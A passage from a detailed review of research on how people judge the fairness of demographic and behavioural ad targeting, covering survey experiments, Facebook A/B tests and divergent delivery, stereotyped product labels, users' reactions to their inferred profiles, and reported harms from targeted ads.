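| Toyota ads in media popular with Black people or with everyone | 490, nearly all Black | 6.06 | 7.11 |
| Doritos ads in media popular with women or with everyone | 495, nearly all women | 6.33 | 7.39 |

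The news articles give the firmer result. Before rating fairness, participants said whether they thought the campaign was aimed at the general public or at a particular race, gender, age group, class or region. Those who read that Toyota would advertise during *Black-ish*, *Scandal* and basketball games, and on hip-hop stations, mostly recognised that the campaign was aimed at a race. In these two experiments, members of the targeted groups also objected. Black participants gave a lower fairness rating to a campaign meant to reach Black people, as women did to one meant to reach women.

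However, choosing hip-hop stations to reach Black customers could seem unfair because it relies on a stereotype. The snack in the other article was a "crunchless" Dorito, which some women may have found silly or insulting once it appeared in women's magazines. Participants may have been reacting to how the company saw them as well as to its choice of audience.

The results with the pictures may instead reflect a preference for ads that show a mix of people. Kim (2023) found that ads for refinancing loans were more effective when they showed more people from minorities, with a smaller but still positive effect among white borrowers. Someone who likes to see a mixed group in a bank ad might rate the alternative as less fair or appropriate without thinking about who else was seeing it. Shaddy and colleagues had checked beforehand that the pictures were about equally attractive, appealing and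 interesting, but a picture can be all of these and still seem to leave people out. The researchers do not report asking these participants whom they thought the bank was trying to reach.

### Seven audiences compared

In January 2025 Shaddy and colleagues compared five kinds of demographic targeting with broad advertising and with targeting by past purchases. Each of 1,388 people on Prolific read one sentence about a company whose new product would appeal to some customers more than others, and one sentence describing a plan for advertising the product. They then rated the plan's fairness from 1 to 9.

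Participants then wrote what made the plan feel fair or unfair. Another 696 people judged how much each comment raised the idea of discrimination. In the right-hand column, zero is roughly the score of an average comment, and higher scores mean the comments raised discrimination more.

| Audience | Fairness | Discrimination in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| A particular race | 3.71 | +0.62 |
| A particular socioeconomic status | 4.64 | +0.24 |
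| A particular gender | 4.92 | +0.19 |
| A particular region | 5.12 | −0.10 |
| A particular age group | 5.17 | 0.00 |
| People who had bought similar products | 5.80 | −0.56 |
| The general public | 5.88 | −0.51 |

All five kinds of demographic targeting scored significantly lower than broad advertising, but only targeting by race and socioeconomic status scored clearly below the midpoint of 5. Gender was not clearly above or below it, and region and age were slightly above. On average, people were neutral about targeting by age and only a little more positive about advertising to everyone, so it would be wrong to report that they find age targeting unfair.

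The absolute scores also vary a good deal between experiments. In September 2022, 975 Mechanical Turk workers read almost the same description and rated targeting by socioeconomic status at 5.91 and broad advertising at 7.70. Their score for targeting by status was therefore higher than the later participants' score for broad advertising, which was 5.88. The participants came from different panels and the wording differed slightly, but this is still a large shift. The later participants may have used a seven-point scale, because their scores of 4.64 and 5.88 would then correspond to about 5.9 and 7.5 out of nine, close to the earlier results. The article gives nine points for both experiments, so this is only a guess. If it is right, every audience except race scored above the midpoint in the later experiment.

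The order of the audiences partly fits the model. In a separate test, people rated race as the least relevant and least controllable of the traits, and past behaviour as the most relevant and most controllable. But age scored at least as well as place, even though people can move and cannot change their age, so controllability alone cannot explain much of the order. People may mind targeting by age less because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age group, or because they think teenagers and pensioners want different things.

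Shaddy and colleagues also used the comments to argue that thoughts of discrimination explain the lower ratings. The discrimination scores statistically accounted for part of the gap between each kind of demographic targeting and broad advertising. But participants wrote their comments after rating the plan, when asked why it felt fair or unfair. Someone who disliked a plan on instinct might have cited discrimination because it seemed a respectable reason. The experiments that change the company's reasons are better evidence, because participants learn the reason before they rate the plan.

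### Reasons that narrow the gap

In five experiments, Shaddy and colleagues varied the audience and either the company's reason or its circumstances. Participants rated the fairness of ads for bandages that a company had designed for its Black customers, and of ads for snacks and other products meant to appeal to women. The gap is the rating for broad advertising minus the rating for targeted advertising, so a negative gap means participants rated targeting as fairer.

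| Reason or circumstance | Targeted | Broad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandages with patterns that Black customers prefer | 6.24 | 6.99 | 0.75 |
| Bandages that match darker skin | 7.20 | 7.17 | −0.03 |
| Snacks that suit women's tastes | 6.41 | 7.39 | 0.98 |
| Snacks that suit women's nutritional needs | 6.97 | 6.59 | −0.38 |
| Snacks for women's tastes, with no figures | 5.90 | 7.40 | 1.50 |
| The same, with figures from a taste test | 6.84 | 7.17 | 0.33 |
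| Large multinational company | 5.94 | 7.28 | 1.34 |
| Small family business | 6.47 | 6.95 | 0.48 |
| Nothing said about other companies | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |
| Targeting described as standard practice | 6.99 | 7.20 | 0.21 |

The bandage result is the weakest. The test of whether the reason matters is the difference between the two gaps (0.75 and −0.03). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time (p = .081), and researchers usually require less than 5%. The direction fits the model, but 399 participants were too few to establish whether the reason matters. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Ads Using Personalized Tracking Raised Privacy Concerns. The Substitute Isn’t Problem-Free* wrongly describes these participants as nearly 400 Black people. Of the participants, 329 were white and 40 were Black, so the experiment provides very little evidence of what Black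 customers think of such ads.

The nutrition experiment had 1,047 participants and a much clearer result. They rated targeting significantly fairer than broad advertising, which Shaddy and colleagues attribute to greater relevance. But a good reason for targeting can evidently also make broad advertising seem less fair. The rating for targeting rose by 0.56, while the rating for broad advertising fell by 0.80, so more than half of the change came from the lower rating for broad advertising. Perhaps selling men a snack made for women's bodies seemed misleading.

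Skin colour and nutritional needs are no easier to change than race and gender. In a separate test, participants who read these reasons rated the groups as more relevant but not as more controllable. Relevance therefore seems able to remove most of the objection on its own, as it often did in the research on hiring.

Figures showing a difference between the groups also helped. Participants who read that about 80% of women liked the snack's taste and texture, compared with 30% of men, no longer rated targeting as significantly less fair. In three follow-up studies with different figures, participants saw targeting as fairer when the difference between the groups was large. People apparently want evidence that the groups differ, not just the company's word.

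Shaddy and colleagues measured how controllable a trait seemed rather than trying to change it. They asked the 975 people who had judged targeting by socioeconomic status how much control people have over their status, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average gap was about 1.8 points, and it narrowed by about 0.36 for each extra point of perceived control. The gap would close completely only when perceived control was nearly five points above the average, so this belief softens the judgement more than it reverses it. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for participants' own status and politics. This is still weaker evidence than the experiments on relevance, because people who believe that the poor could become rich by trying harder may differ in other ways, and participants gave their views on control after rating the ad.

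The last four rows of the table concern intent. People judged targeting by a small business with a tight budget less harshly than targeting by a multinational with "virtually unlimited resources", but they still rated it as less fair than broad advertising. A separate test had confirmed that discrimination by a small company seems less intentional. The article's description of the experiment on company size matches the two advertising plans to the wrong groups, apparently by mistake, but its table of results leaves little doubt about which way the ratings went.

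Describing targeting as standard practice almost closed the gap, but the description also gave a reason for the practice. Participants read that companies target by demographics because this makes the ads more likely to reach the people most interested in the product. The experiment therefore can't show whether people excused the company because other companies do the same or because they had learned what targeting is for. A version that called the practice standard without giving a reason would separate the two explanations.

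People might be more lenient towards an algorithm than a person if they find unintended unequal treatment easier to forgive. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes a study in which more than 350 people imagined buying insurance priced by age, gender and socioeconomic status. They thought the prices were fairer when an algorithm set them than when a sales manager did. Plane and colleagues found no such difference for their job ad, possibly because a sales manager who charges women more is easier to picture and blame than the unnamed human at a company in the job-ad story.

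The advertised product also matters. In a supplemental study with nearly 1,000 participants, the ad offered either a low-interest student loan or a high-interest payday loan.

| Product | Aimed at a race | Broad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-interest student loan | 3.28 | 7.13 | 3.85 |
| High-interest payday loan | 2.27 | 4.05 | 1.78 |

Shaddy and colleagues tested whether targeting seems worse when the product is harmful. The targeted payday loan ad got the lowest rating, but the gap between targeted and untargeted ads was smaller because people disliked payday loan ads whoever saw them. The gap for the student loan was more than twice as large as any in the experiments on bandages and snacks, probably because people of every race could use a cheap loan and would lose more by not hearing about it than by missing an ad for snacks. Most of the 14 experiments used everyday products such as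 snacks and bandages, so they may understate how strongly people object when a company aims ads for loans, homes or jobs at one group.

### Past purchases without the tracking

Ratings for targeting by past purchases (5.80) and for broad advertising (5.88) did not differ significantly. Shaddy and colleagues had expected targeting by behaviour to be rated better than targeting by demographics, since people choose what they buy and their choices give some indication of what they want. Yet majorities in the 2019 three-country survey rejected the use of browsing and search history.

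Much of this conflict may come from what participants read. The plan was to advertise to "people who have purchased similar products in the past", and the description left out how the company knew about those purchases. Participants could easily picture a shop writing to its own customers. On the web, the same words might describe a company that follows people from site to site or buys their records from a data broker. The McCombs School of Business' *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers*, which describes experiments on personalised ads, reports that some people find such ads ambiguous and intrusive. "Consumers do not like to be watched," says Hoyer, one of the researchers, but nothing in the sentence about past purchases would make people feel watched.

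Purchases are also less sensitive than browsing. In the same three-country survey, opinion on the use of purchase history was close to evenly divided, so the conflict is smaller if one compares only the results on purchases. The experiment also asked about an advertising plan, while the survey asked about recording and using data, so the acceptability gap may explain some of the conflict.

Leaving out the tracking probably does not fully explain the result. The job-ad story by Plane and colleagues mentioned people's visits to technology job sites, and respondents still objected less to targeting based on those visits than to targeting by race. People may consider behaviour a fairer basis for choosing an audience but still dislike the surveillance needed to observe it. An experiment could check this by telling some participants that the shop used its own sales records and others that it bought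 the records from a broker. If the rating fell only in the second group, the objection would be to how the company got the data.

The answer matters to advertisers because, as Shaddy and colleagues point out, privacy rules and Apple's option to refuse tracking have led many of them back to demographic targeting. If a company stops tracking a woman's browsing and instead shows her an ad because she is a woman, it knows less about her but has a worse reason for choosing her. The change may therefore reduce complaints about privacy but provoke complaints about unfairness.

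### What the Facebook campaigns measured

Shaddy and colleagues also ran two ad campaigns on Facebook in 2023, using Meta's A/B test tool, which compares two or more versions of an ad. All the ads went to American women aged 21 to 44, reaching 135,189 in the first campaign and 377,962 in the second. The generic version of the first ad read "We thought you should be the first to know." The other version put "You're a woman" before this and added "FOR WOMEN" to the picture. The figures give the share of women who clicked.

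| Product and date | Generic | "For women" |
|---|---|---|
| Hard seltzer, March | 1.39% | 0.86% |
| Hard seltzer, September | 0.93% | 0.74% |
| Vitamin seltzer, September | 0.68% | 0.68% |

The vitamin seltzer contained carotene, calcium and collagen, which people in an earlier test had considered somewhat more relevant to women than to men. The researchers expected this to make the "for women" wording more acceptable, and the gap in click rates between the gendered and generic ads did disappear. But women were no more likely to click on an ad "for women" when it offered vitamins (0.68%) than when it offered alcohol (0.74%). The gap closed because the generic vitamin ad did worse than the generic alcohol ad. This suggests that relevance didn't make the gendered ad more appealing, although vitamin seltzer may be less popular overall, which could have hidden such an effect.

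Only women saw the ads, so the campaigns compared two ways of addressing a targeted group, with nominally the same audience for each. A woman might ignore a drink "for women" because the label seems unfair or patronising, or because she wants something to share with her husband, and click data can't distinguish between these reasons.

The two versions may also have reached different kinds of women. Meta randomly decides which version each user is eligible to see, but its software then favours the eligible users who seem most likely to respond to that version. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call the result *divergent delivery*. In their example, a landscaper compares an ad about beautiful gardens with one about saving water. If the software shows the second ad mostly to nature lovers, who would have liked any ad from this landscaper, that ad will seem more persuasive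 than it is.

In Braun and Schwartz's 2018 test of job ads for the City of Detroit, women made up 52.2% of the people who saw Facebook ads for a domestic violence officer, but 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. They could detect the difference only because Facebook reported gender. Facebook's software uses much more information about users than the company reports to advertisers, so groups that match on age and gender can still differ in other ways.

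A simple calculation shows how this could have produced the seltzer result. Suppose some women click on 2% of ads and the rest click on 0.5%, whichever version they see. If the frequent clickers make up 60% of the audience for the generic ad, its click rate will be 1.40% (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.5%). If they make up 24% of the audience for the "for women" ad, its rate will be 0.86%. These are almost exactly the rates in the first campaign, even though the wording has no effect on anyone in this example.

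Braun and Schwartz measure divergence with an odds ratio, where 1 means no divergence. In their example, the odds that a viewer is a frequent clicker are 60 to 40 for one ad and 24 to 76 for the other, so the ratio is 4.75. The gender difference between the two Detroit ads gives a ratio of only about 1.2, so the example requires unusually lopsided delivery. It would require less if women differed more in how often they click, and traits that Facebook doesn't report could diverge more than gender did. The better ad can appear worse if its delivery is unfavourable enough.

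Evidence from Meta suggests that such imbalance is common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 of these tests from spring 2025. In 22% of the comparisons of user characteristics, the audiences for two versions of an ad differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. The five researchers, four of whom work for Meta (one part-time), stress that the tool is meant to work this way, because advertisers want to know how an ad will perform with its usual delivery.

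Advertisers can reduce the imbalance. Burtch and colleagues advise them to aim to reach as many different people as possible, choose where the ad appears, limit how often each person sees it, and keep everything except the ad the same. They found no sign of imbalance in the three tests that met their strictest conditions, nor in 17 older ones. Shaddy and colleagues used the same audience for both versions but told Facebook to aim for clicks, which can lead the software to show each ad to different kinds of people.

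They acknowledge that Facebook's tool does not truly randomise, an acknowledgement that the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) asks academic researchers to make. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviews 133 published studies based on such tools and reports that most are wrongly presented as randomised experiments.

Shaddy and colleagues argue that divergent delivery could explain why the gap appeared for alcohol and not for vitamins only if it affected the two products differently. But it could easily have done so, since the software might show ads for an alcoholic drink and a vitamin drink to quite different women. Their stronger defence is that an advertiser who ran these campaigns would get these click rates, whatever caused them, and that the gendered seltzer ad did worse even though the software was set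 to show it to the women most likely to click. The campaigns are decent evidence that advertising a drink "for women" can be bad for business, but they add little to the evidence on fairness.

### Participants, prompts and MBA students

The evidence on fairness comes from the 14 experiments, all conducted on members of American online panels. Paid panel members answer many questionnaires, and Americans may be particularly alert to race, so other people may react differently. Men and women reacted alike in 13 of the 14 experiments, but the samples were too small to show reliably whether people of different races also reacted alike.

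Almost all the participants also answered a direct question about fairness, which they might never have asked themselves. Someone scrolling past a bank ad with only white faces may not wonder who else is seeing it. Shaddy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that journalists and regulators sometimes put the question to the public. The ratings are therefore a better guide to how people would react to a news story about a company's targeting than to what they think as they scroll.

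People who plan advertising may see targeting differently from the public. Shaddy and colleagues surveyed 164 full-time MBA students, all present or future managers, at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students did not consider demographic targeting less fair than broad advertising, though with so few of them, the survey could have missed a modest difference. The result fits the experiment in which members of the public became much more accepting of targeting after reading that it is standard practice and what it is for. Business students already know both. A manager who judges a campaign's fairness by colleagues' reactions could easily miss an objection that customers would raise.

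## How people react to being stereotyped by ads and profiles

A label based on a stereotype can drive away the people a company wants to attract. In one experiment, 51% of women chose a purple calculator over a green one, but only 24% did so when the purple one was labelled "for women". People's reactions to the profiles that platforms build of them are harder to predict. Some laugh at a wrong category, others feel misrepresented by it, and some are most disturbed when the category is right.

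The researchers mostly measured what people chose, how comfortable they felt or what harm they described. They rarely asked about fairness, and a person can find an ad offensive without thinking she was treated unfairly.

### Content, audience and profile

An ad's content can repeat a stereotype. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Volkswagen ad that the British advertising regulator banned. The ad contrasted the roles of men and women in a way that reinforced stereotypes about who belongs in technical fields.

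An ad with harmless content can also reach someone because of a stereotype. In a survey reported in *The Slow Violence of Surveillance Capitalism* (Wu, Bice and colleagues, 2023), a woman said she saw ads for Botox and plastic surgeons "EVERYWHERE" after entering her age on Instagram. She felt that this promoted ageism.

Finally, a platform can put someone in a category because of a stereotype, regardless of which ads it then shows them. A man Plane interviewed for her thesis found Latino music among the interests Facebook had inferred about him. He had never listened to it and believed Facebook had listed it only because he had identified himself as Hispanic.

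Showing the Botox ads to everyone would answer the woman's complaint about being singled out. The Volkswagen ad itself contained a stereotype, so showing it to everyone would only spread that stereotype. The man could object to his profile even if no advertiser used it. Neither he nor the woman could see how the platform had made its decision, so both were guessing that a stereotype was the cause.

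Many cases combine these problems. In the bank ads that Shaddy and colleagues tested, the people in the picture were also the only clue to whom the ads were aimed at. Stereotyped content still appears common enough to matter, since Facebook's own research, *Diverse and inclusive representation in online advertising*, found that stereotypes persisted in ad campaigns and that some groups were underrepresented.

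### Ads as implied labels

An ad may change how people see themselves if they believe a company chose it because of their browsing. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, call such an ad an implied social label. They explain the idea in an article for The Conversation, *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*. In a classic study, people who had given to charity were more likely to give again if someone had called them charitable. Summers and colleagues thought that a behaviourally targeted ad could have a similar effect without using a word like "charitable".

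Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment in which 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then all saw the same ad for Eatery 21, an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad was based on their browsing and others that it was based on traits such as their age and gender. They gave the rest no explanation.

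Students who believed the ad was based on their browsing were more likely than the others to say it suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food and to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students given a demographic explanation for the ad were no more likely to buy the coupon than those given no explanation.

According to Summers and colleagues, a student who learns that her browsing led to the ad concludes that the advertiser has inferred something about her. If the inference seems plausible, she adjusts her view of herself and acts accordingly. An ad aimed at all young women gives her no information about herself as an individual, which is probably why the demographic explanation had no effect.

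The change can extend beyond the advertised product. In another experiment, people who thought they had been shown an ad for an environmentally friendly product because of their browsing saw themselves as greener and were more willing to give money to an environmental cause.

The effect disappears if people don't know that the ad was based on their behaviour, or if the label doesn't fit. Ads for outdoor products did not change how people with no interest in the outdoors saw themselves. Google's label "Parents of toddlers" would presumably not make Nadia, who has no children, feel like a parent.

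The labels in these experiments were also flattering or at least harmless. Most people would be glad to be told they seem sophisticated. The college students in the restaurant experiment may have been especially receptive, since the researchers say most of the students they teach think behavioural targeting is great. An unflattering label might have a different effect. One woman told Wu and colleagues that every weight-loss ad she saw seemed to confirm her embarrassment about her appearance. This fits the idea of an implied label, but she was already embarrassed, and nobody knows how she would have felt without the ads.

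Demographic targeting, which is closer to stereotyping, had the weaker effect on students' plans to buy, so people may resent a stereotype without coming to believe it.

### Products "for women" and "for Asians"

In 2012 the pen maker Bic began selling pastel "For Her" pens, and women responded with sarcastic reviews. In *Calculators for Women*, Kim, Barasz and colleagues (2023) report six studies on why such products alienate the people they are supposed to attract. The first three were about women and the other three about members of racial minorities.

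In one study, participants chose between a green and a purple calculator for solving maths problems. Some saw unlabelled calculators, while others saw the purple one labelled "for women" and the green one "for men". The label cut the share of women choosing purple from 51% to 24%, according to Acumen's *Gender appeal marketing*, which reports on an earlier version of the research. Even without labels, the women in the study had almost no preference for purple, so the stereotype barely applied to them.

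Some women may have taken "for women" to mean a simpler or worse calculator. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kim told Acumen that customers would also accept a lower-quality product to avoid one with such a label.

Kim and colleagues found that people avoid a product when its label evokes a stereotype about a marginalised group. They attribute this to *categorisation threat*, the feeling of being reduced to a single identity against your will. The effect was strongest among people who felt that their own group was marginalised, according to UVA Darden School of Business' *Identity-Based Alienation*. The same article describes a study from the 2016 American presidential election, in which women rejected the message that they should vote for Hillary Clinton because she was a woman.

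Esade's *Calculators for women?* reports that people were less interested in products whose messages relied on a positive stereotype about their marginalised group. This seems to conflict with the restaurant experiment, in which a flattering label made students keener to buy. The results probably differ because the students thought they had earned the compliment through their own browsing, whereas a positive stereotype credits someone with a quality merely for belonging to a group.

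In another study, Kim and colleagues offered Asian consumers cooking oil flavoured with ginger and garlic. The label "for Asians" significantly reduced their interest, but with "for Asians and food lovers" interest was about as high as with no label. The researchers conclude that mentioning several identities keeps people from feeling reduced to one. However, almost anyone can be a food lover, so participants may have welcomed the wider audience more than the second identity. A label such as "for Asian parents" would help to separate these explanations, because it adds an identity but narrows the audience.

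In the final study, labelling a sulphate-free shampoo as suited to the needs of Black women made them more interested in buying it. This fits the bandage experiment by Shaddy and colleagues, in which a practical reason seemed to make targeting more acceptable, even though that experiment measured fairness ratings rather than interest in buying.

Who else is present can also affect how people react to a stereotyped product. In *The Influence of Incidental Tokenism on Private Evaluations of Stereotype-Typifying Products*, Paul, Parker and Dommer (2020) report five studies of people who happened to be the only member of their group present, such as a woman queuing in a shop among men. This lowered people's private opinions of products that typify negative stereotypes about their group, but not of every product linked to the group. Paul and colleagues argue that standing out brings the stereotypes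 to mind and makes people want to distance themselves from them.

The studies did not involve targeted ads, but they suggest that the same woman could be indifferent to a pink gadget at home and dislike it at a meeting full of men. Averaging reactions to a stereotyped ad would hide this difference.

These experiments are good evidence that stereotyped labels can lose a company customers. They are weaker evidence about whether people think the labels are unfair. A woman who picks the green calculator may find the purple one's label silly, patronising or unfair, and her choice doesn't show which.

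### Looking up one's own profile

Büchi, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of algorithmic profiling*, asked 292 American Facebook users to look up the interests and categories that Facebook had assigned to them. The survey began in late November 2019. Participants came from Prolific and typically spent 19 minutes on it. Only 21% had visited the list of interests before, and only 13% had visited the list of categories.

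Asked how well the categories reflected them as a person, 47.6% of participants said they were accurate and 27.7% said they were inaccurate, which leaves about a quarter in between. The researchers also asked for first impressions in participants' own words, and these varied widely:

- Some were shocked by how much Facebook knew, and one called the amount of data "terrifying".
- Some were angry, including one who was upset that Facebook "made the decisions for me".
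- Some were unsurprised, because they had long assumed that Facebook collected everything.
- Some were underwhelmed, because the profile contained little about them or seemed useless for advertising.
- Some were amused, including a white woman whom Facebook had apparently classified as a Black man.

Büchi and colleagues call the underwhelmed reaction *algorithmic disillusionment*, the discovery that a system is less capable than people had imagined. This reaction may be partly misplaced because, as the researchers point out, Facebook almost certainly shows users only a selected list, so a sparse profile doesn't mean that Facebook knows little about them.

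The amused woman's reaction is also little evidence about fairness, because she was judging a funny mistake rather than its consequences. Büchi and colleagues wonder whether such users would still be disillusioned rather than alarmed if a company denied them a loan because of a wrong category. In advertising, the mistake could have kept her from seeing a job ad, and she would have had no way to connect the two.

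Participants often tried to work out why they had been put in a category. One person whom Facebook had linked to a "multicultural" category suggested it was because they had Black relatives and a few close Black friends on the site. If so, Facebook had inferred something about this person from other people's race. But the respondent was guessing, like the man with Latino music in his profile.

### Wrong guesses and right ones

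Plane's interviews suggest that people mind wrong inferences more than right ones, while the Facebook survey suggests the opposite. Between April and June 2017, Plane interviewed 15 people from the Washington and Baltimore area for 40 to 57 minutes each. The participants logged into their own Google and Facebook accounts, went through the interests listed there, and rated the profiles as about 70% accurate on average.

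Nine of 14 participants (64%) felt more uncomfortable about inaccurate interests than accurate ones. Plane left one other participant out of this figure. One of the nine said a wrong interest "doesn't accurately represent me". With only 14 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, even if Plane had chosen them at random from the population.

Some mistakes did not bother people. One woman was surprised to find basketball in her profile, but had no problem with it once she realised that her husband must have used her computer. Another understood why Google had listed lighting and home repair, because she had once looked up how to install a kitchen light. Both could trace the error to an actual search. An error that seems to come from someone's ethnicity has no such innocent explanation, which may be why it feels more like a judgement about the person.

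Büchi and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants were only mildly surprised by inaccurate inferences and more concerned about accurate ones. They based this on written comments and did not report how many people felt each way, so their finding is no stronger as evidence than Plane's percentage.

Differences in what the profiles contained may explain much of the conflict. Plane's participants were discussing interests, such as music and couponing, where a correct guess reveals little. Some participants in the Facebook survey were reacting to the use of their education, relationship status or employment, which are more personal, so a correct guess is more intrusive.

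In Plane's interviews, seven participants rated their profiles as more than 70% accurate. Five of them felt little or no discomfort, but two were very uncomfortable with the level of detail. One of the two, the man who objected to the incorrect Latino music entry in his profile, was also concerned that Facebook had correctly listed classical music, which he remembered listening to only on Spotify.

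*Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising* reports that people were sometimes more comfortable with an ad when its topic was relevant to them and sometimes less. This supports the view that accuracy alone does not determine how people react. Asking whether accurate or inaccurate inferences are worse is therefore probably too general. A better survey would ask about right and wrong guesses on the same subject, such as music, health or sexuality.

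### Harms in people's own words

The most detailed accounts of distressing ads come from the survey by Wu and colleagues, who asked 1,275 American adults on Prolific whether they had recently felt violated by behavioural advertising. About a third (420) said yes and took part in the main survey, and 315 of them agreed to describe an experience. The researchers sorted the accounts into four overlapping kinds of harm.

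| Harm | Examples from the accounts |
|---|---|
| Psychological distress | Feeling stalked by an ad, or suspecting that a phone had overheard a conversation |
| Loss of autonomy | Lingerie ads appearing on a work computer in front of a colleague |
| Constriction of behaviour | No longer booking therapy online after seeing ads about depression and trauma |
| Algorithmic marginalisation and traumatisation | Ads that drew attention to a person's age, gender identity, illness or grief |

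The typology shows what can go wrong but not how often, because everyone in the main survey had already reported feeling violated. Asking for a "privacy-violating" experience also probably discouraged people from describing other problems, such as missing out on an offer. The typology may also leave out some of the most painful experiences, since 105 people chose not to describe what had happened.

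The fourth kind of harm is closest to stereotyping. A transgender man who had not come out on Facebook began seeing ads there for chest binders and hormone therapy, though he had not shopped for them. Another transgender participant was looking at a phone beside colleagues when an ad for a large trans pride flag appeared. The participant quickly put the phone away and now avoids opening it when they are in the room. In both cases the ads fitted the person, and the danger was that somebody else might see them.

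Other participants objected to how ads portrayed them. One person recently diagnosed with autism saw Facebook ads for supplements and lifestyle changes that would supposedly make people "less autistic", and found them hurtful and misleading. Another disliked an ad that depicted people with ADHD as "closed off and goofy", and worried that others who saw it were now judging them.

People with eating disorders described ads as triggers. One participant, who used an anonymous eating-disorder forum, started seeing ads for weight-loss programmes elsewhere online and called them constant reminders of the problem. Wu and colleagues cite Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022), who studied weight-loss ads and people with histories of disordered eating, and who argue that what an advertising system treats as an interest can be a vulnerability. Someone whose illness leads her to read about dieting every day may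 look like an ideal customer for a diet plan.

In a milder case, one of Plane's participants was so annoyed by a Facebook ad about losing an enormous amount of weight that she phoned a friend to complain about "the nerve of them".

Some of these accounts of harm include judgements that resemble judgements of fairness. Several participants felt discriminated against. A person with a history of opiate abuse had no objection to the treatment programme in an ad, or to the company behind it, but objected to the procedure Facebook had used to select the audience. The complaint about the autism ads was mainly about what they said, and would have applied however Facebook had chosen the audience. A survey that asked only "How harmful was this ad?" would not distinguish between these two complaints.

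People also played down their experiences, with remarks such as "it may not seem like a hugely violating deal". Wu and colleagues borrow the term *slow violence* for harms small enough to ignore individually but that build up over years. If they are right, asking people about a single ad will tend to understate the harm.

Only 17 of the 315 people who shared an experience in the survey were Black, and most were white, so the survey cannot show how often Black users see racial stereotypes in ads or how they react to them.

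### When everyone sees the same stereotype

An ad can reach men and women equally and still demean women. An advertiser could show the Volkswagen ad to 1,000 men and 1,000 women and pass a test of equal exposure, but all 2,000 people would see the stereotype. Quaresmini and colleagues use such cases to argue that fairness in advertising depends on more than who sees which ad. Their other example is a Dutch billboard that advertised a white PlayStation with the slogan "White is coming" and racialised imagery. Sony withdrew it after critics called it racist.

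They base their alternative on the work of the philosopher Miranda Fricker. *Hermeneutical injustice*, in her account, occurs when people lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of their own experience. A standard example is a woman whose boss harassed her before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Quaresmini and colleagues argue that ads spread such concepts, and that ad delivery can cause harm in two ways:

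- *Deprivation* occurs when useful information doesn't reach a group. If ads about Alzheimer's disease go mainly to older people, a younger person with early symptoms may not recognise them.
- *Distortion* occurs when people repeatedly see a narrow or sensational version of an idea. Ads with broad checklists of ADHD symptoms may lead people to misclassify themselves.

The autism ads in the survey by Wu and colleagues fit the second description well, since someone with a new diagnosis was still learning what it meant. The Volkswagen and PlayStation ads fit less well because people who saw them already had the concepts of sexism and racism, and critics used those concepts to object. Quaresmini and colleagues distinguish harmful portrayals from gaps in understanding, and these two ads seem to belong with the former. They still support the point that equal exposure does not make an ad's content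 fair.

The evidence for the fuller theory is thin. Quaresmini and colleagues reanalysed surveys from 1986 and 1987 about British AIDS-prevention advertising, in which heterosexual respondents were less likely than homosexual ones to report high exposure. Respondents who had seen the ads were more likely to report moderate or no change in their behaviour than substantial change. The researchers treat these patterns as exploratory, and there are other possible explanations. For example, many people at low risk may have had little to change. The surveys also did not ask people to rate the fairness of the ads.

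They also simulated an advertising system that could account for hermeneutical harm. When the system pursued only economic value, it showed too few ads to the disadvantaged group. When missing the ads mattered a great deal, requiring more equal delivery reduced the harm at a modest cost. Without that requirement, a system that gave heavy weight to hermeneutical harm could concentrate the ads on the disadvantaged group.

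Sending most HIV-prevention ads to gay men might inform many who needed the information, but it would also single them out, which could create a new problem for them. One gay man told Wu and colleagues that ads for gay men's underwear felt wrong and potentially dangerous because somebody else might see them. A health ad on his phone could expose him in the same way, even if its message were useful and respectful.

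## What explanations and controls do to people's judgements

Telling people why they are seeing an ad can put them off it, depending on what the explanation reveals. In experiments, people lost interest in an ad after learning that a company had tracked them on another website or guessed something about them. Learning that the company had used their clicks on the same site, or facts they had supplied, made no significant difference. Most of this research measured worry about surveillance or interest in a product, not fairness. There seems to be no experiment on whether letting people adjust or switch off targeting makes it seem fairer.

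### A tote bag that follows people

Retargeting means showing people ads for something they have already looked at on another site. Tutella (2026), in *Consumers, oblivious of being targeted, find online ads helpful*, describes an experiment led by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, who asked 345 people to evaluate the design of four mock websites. Everyone began at a shop selling tote bags, then visited a fan blog, an online portfolio and a news site, all with banner ads down both sides of the page.

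The researchers randomly varied how many of the last three sites showed ads for tote bags, from none to all three. Half the participants also saw a cue above the ads that they could click to find out why they were seeing those ads. Afterwards, participants rated how helpful the ads were, how much they felt watched and whether they would click on an ad.

People found persistent retargeting helpful, and it made them more willing to click. But it also made them feel more watched, which worsened their attitudes towards the ads. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the cue also made people feel more watched, especially those who had seen no tote bag ads after leaving the shop.

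People who had seen the tote bag ads on one site after another had probably noticed the tracking already, so they learned little from the cue. The others had no reason to think about tracking until the cue appeared. Their worry was unfounded within the experiment, because nobody had retargeted them.

This explanation is tentative. The experiment had eight groups of about 43 people each, which is too few to show reliably that a cue affects some groups more than others, and Tutella gives no effect sizes. It is also unclear how many people clicked on the cue. If few did, the experiment mainly shows how people react to a label rather than to an explanation.

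Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks shoppers see good intentions behind retargeted ads. However, an ad can be helpful even if the advertiser cares only about selling bags, and participants who found the ads helpful may not have thought them fair. Tote bags are also a harmless subject, and someone who had looked up divorce lawyers might find it less helpful to see ads for them on a fan blog.

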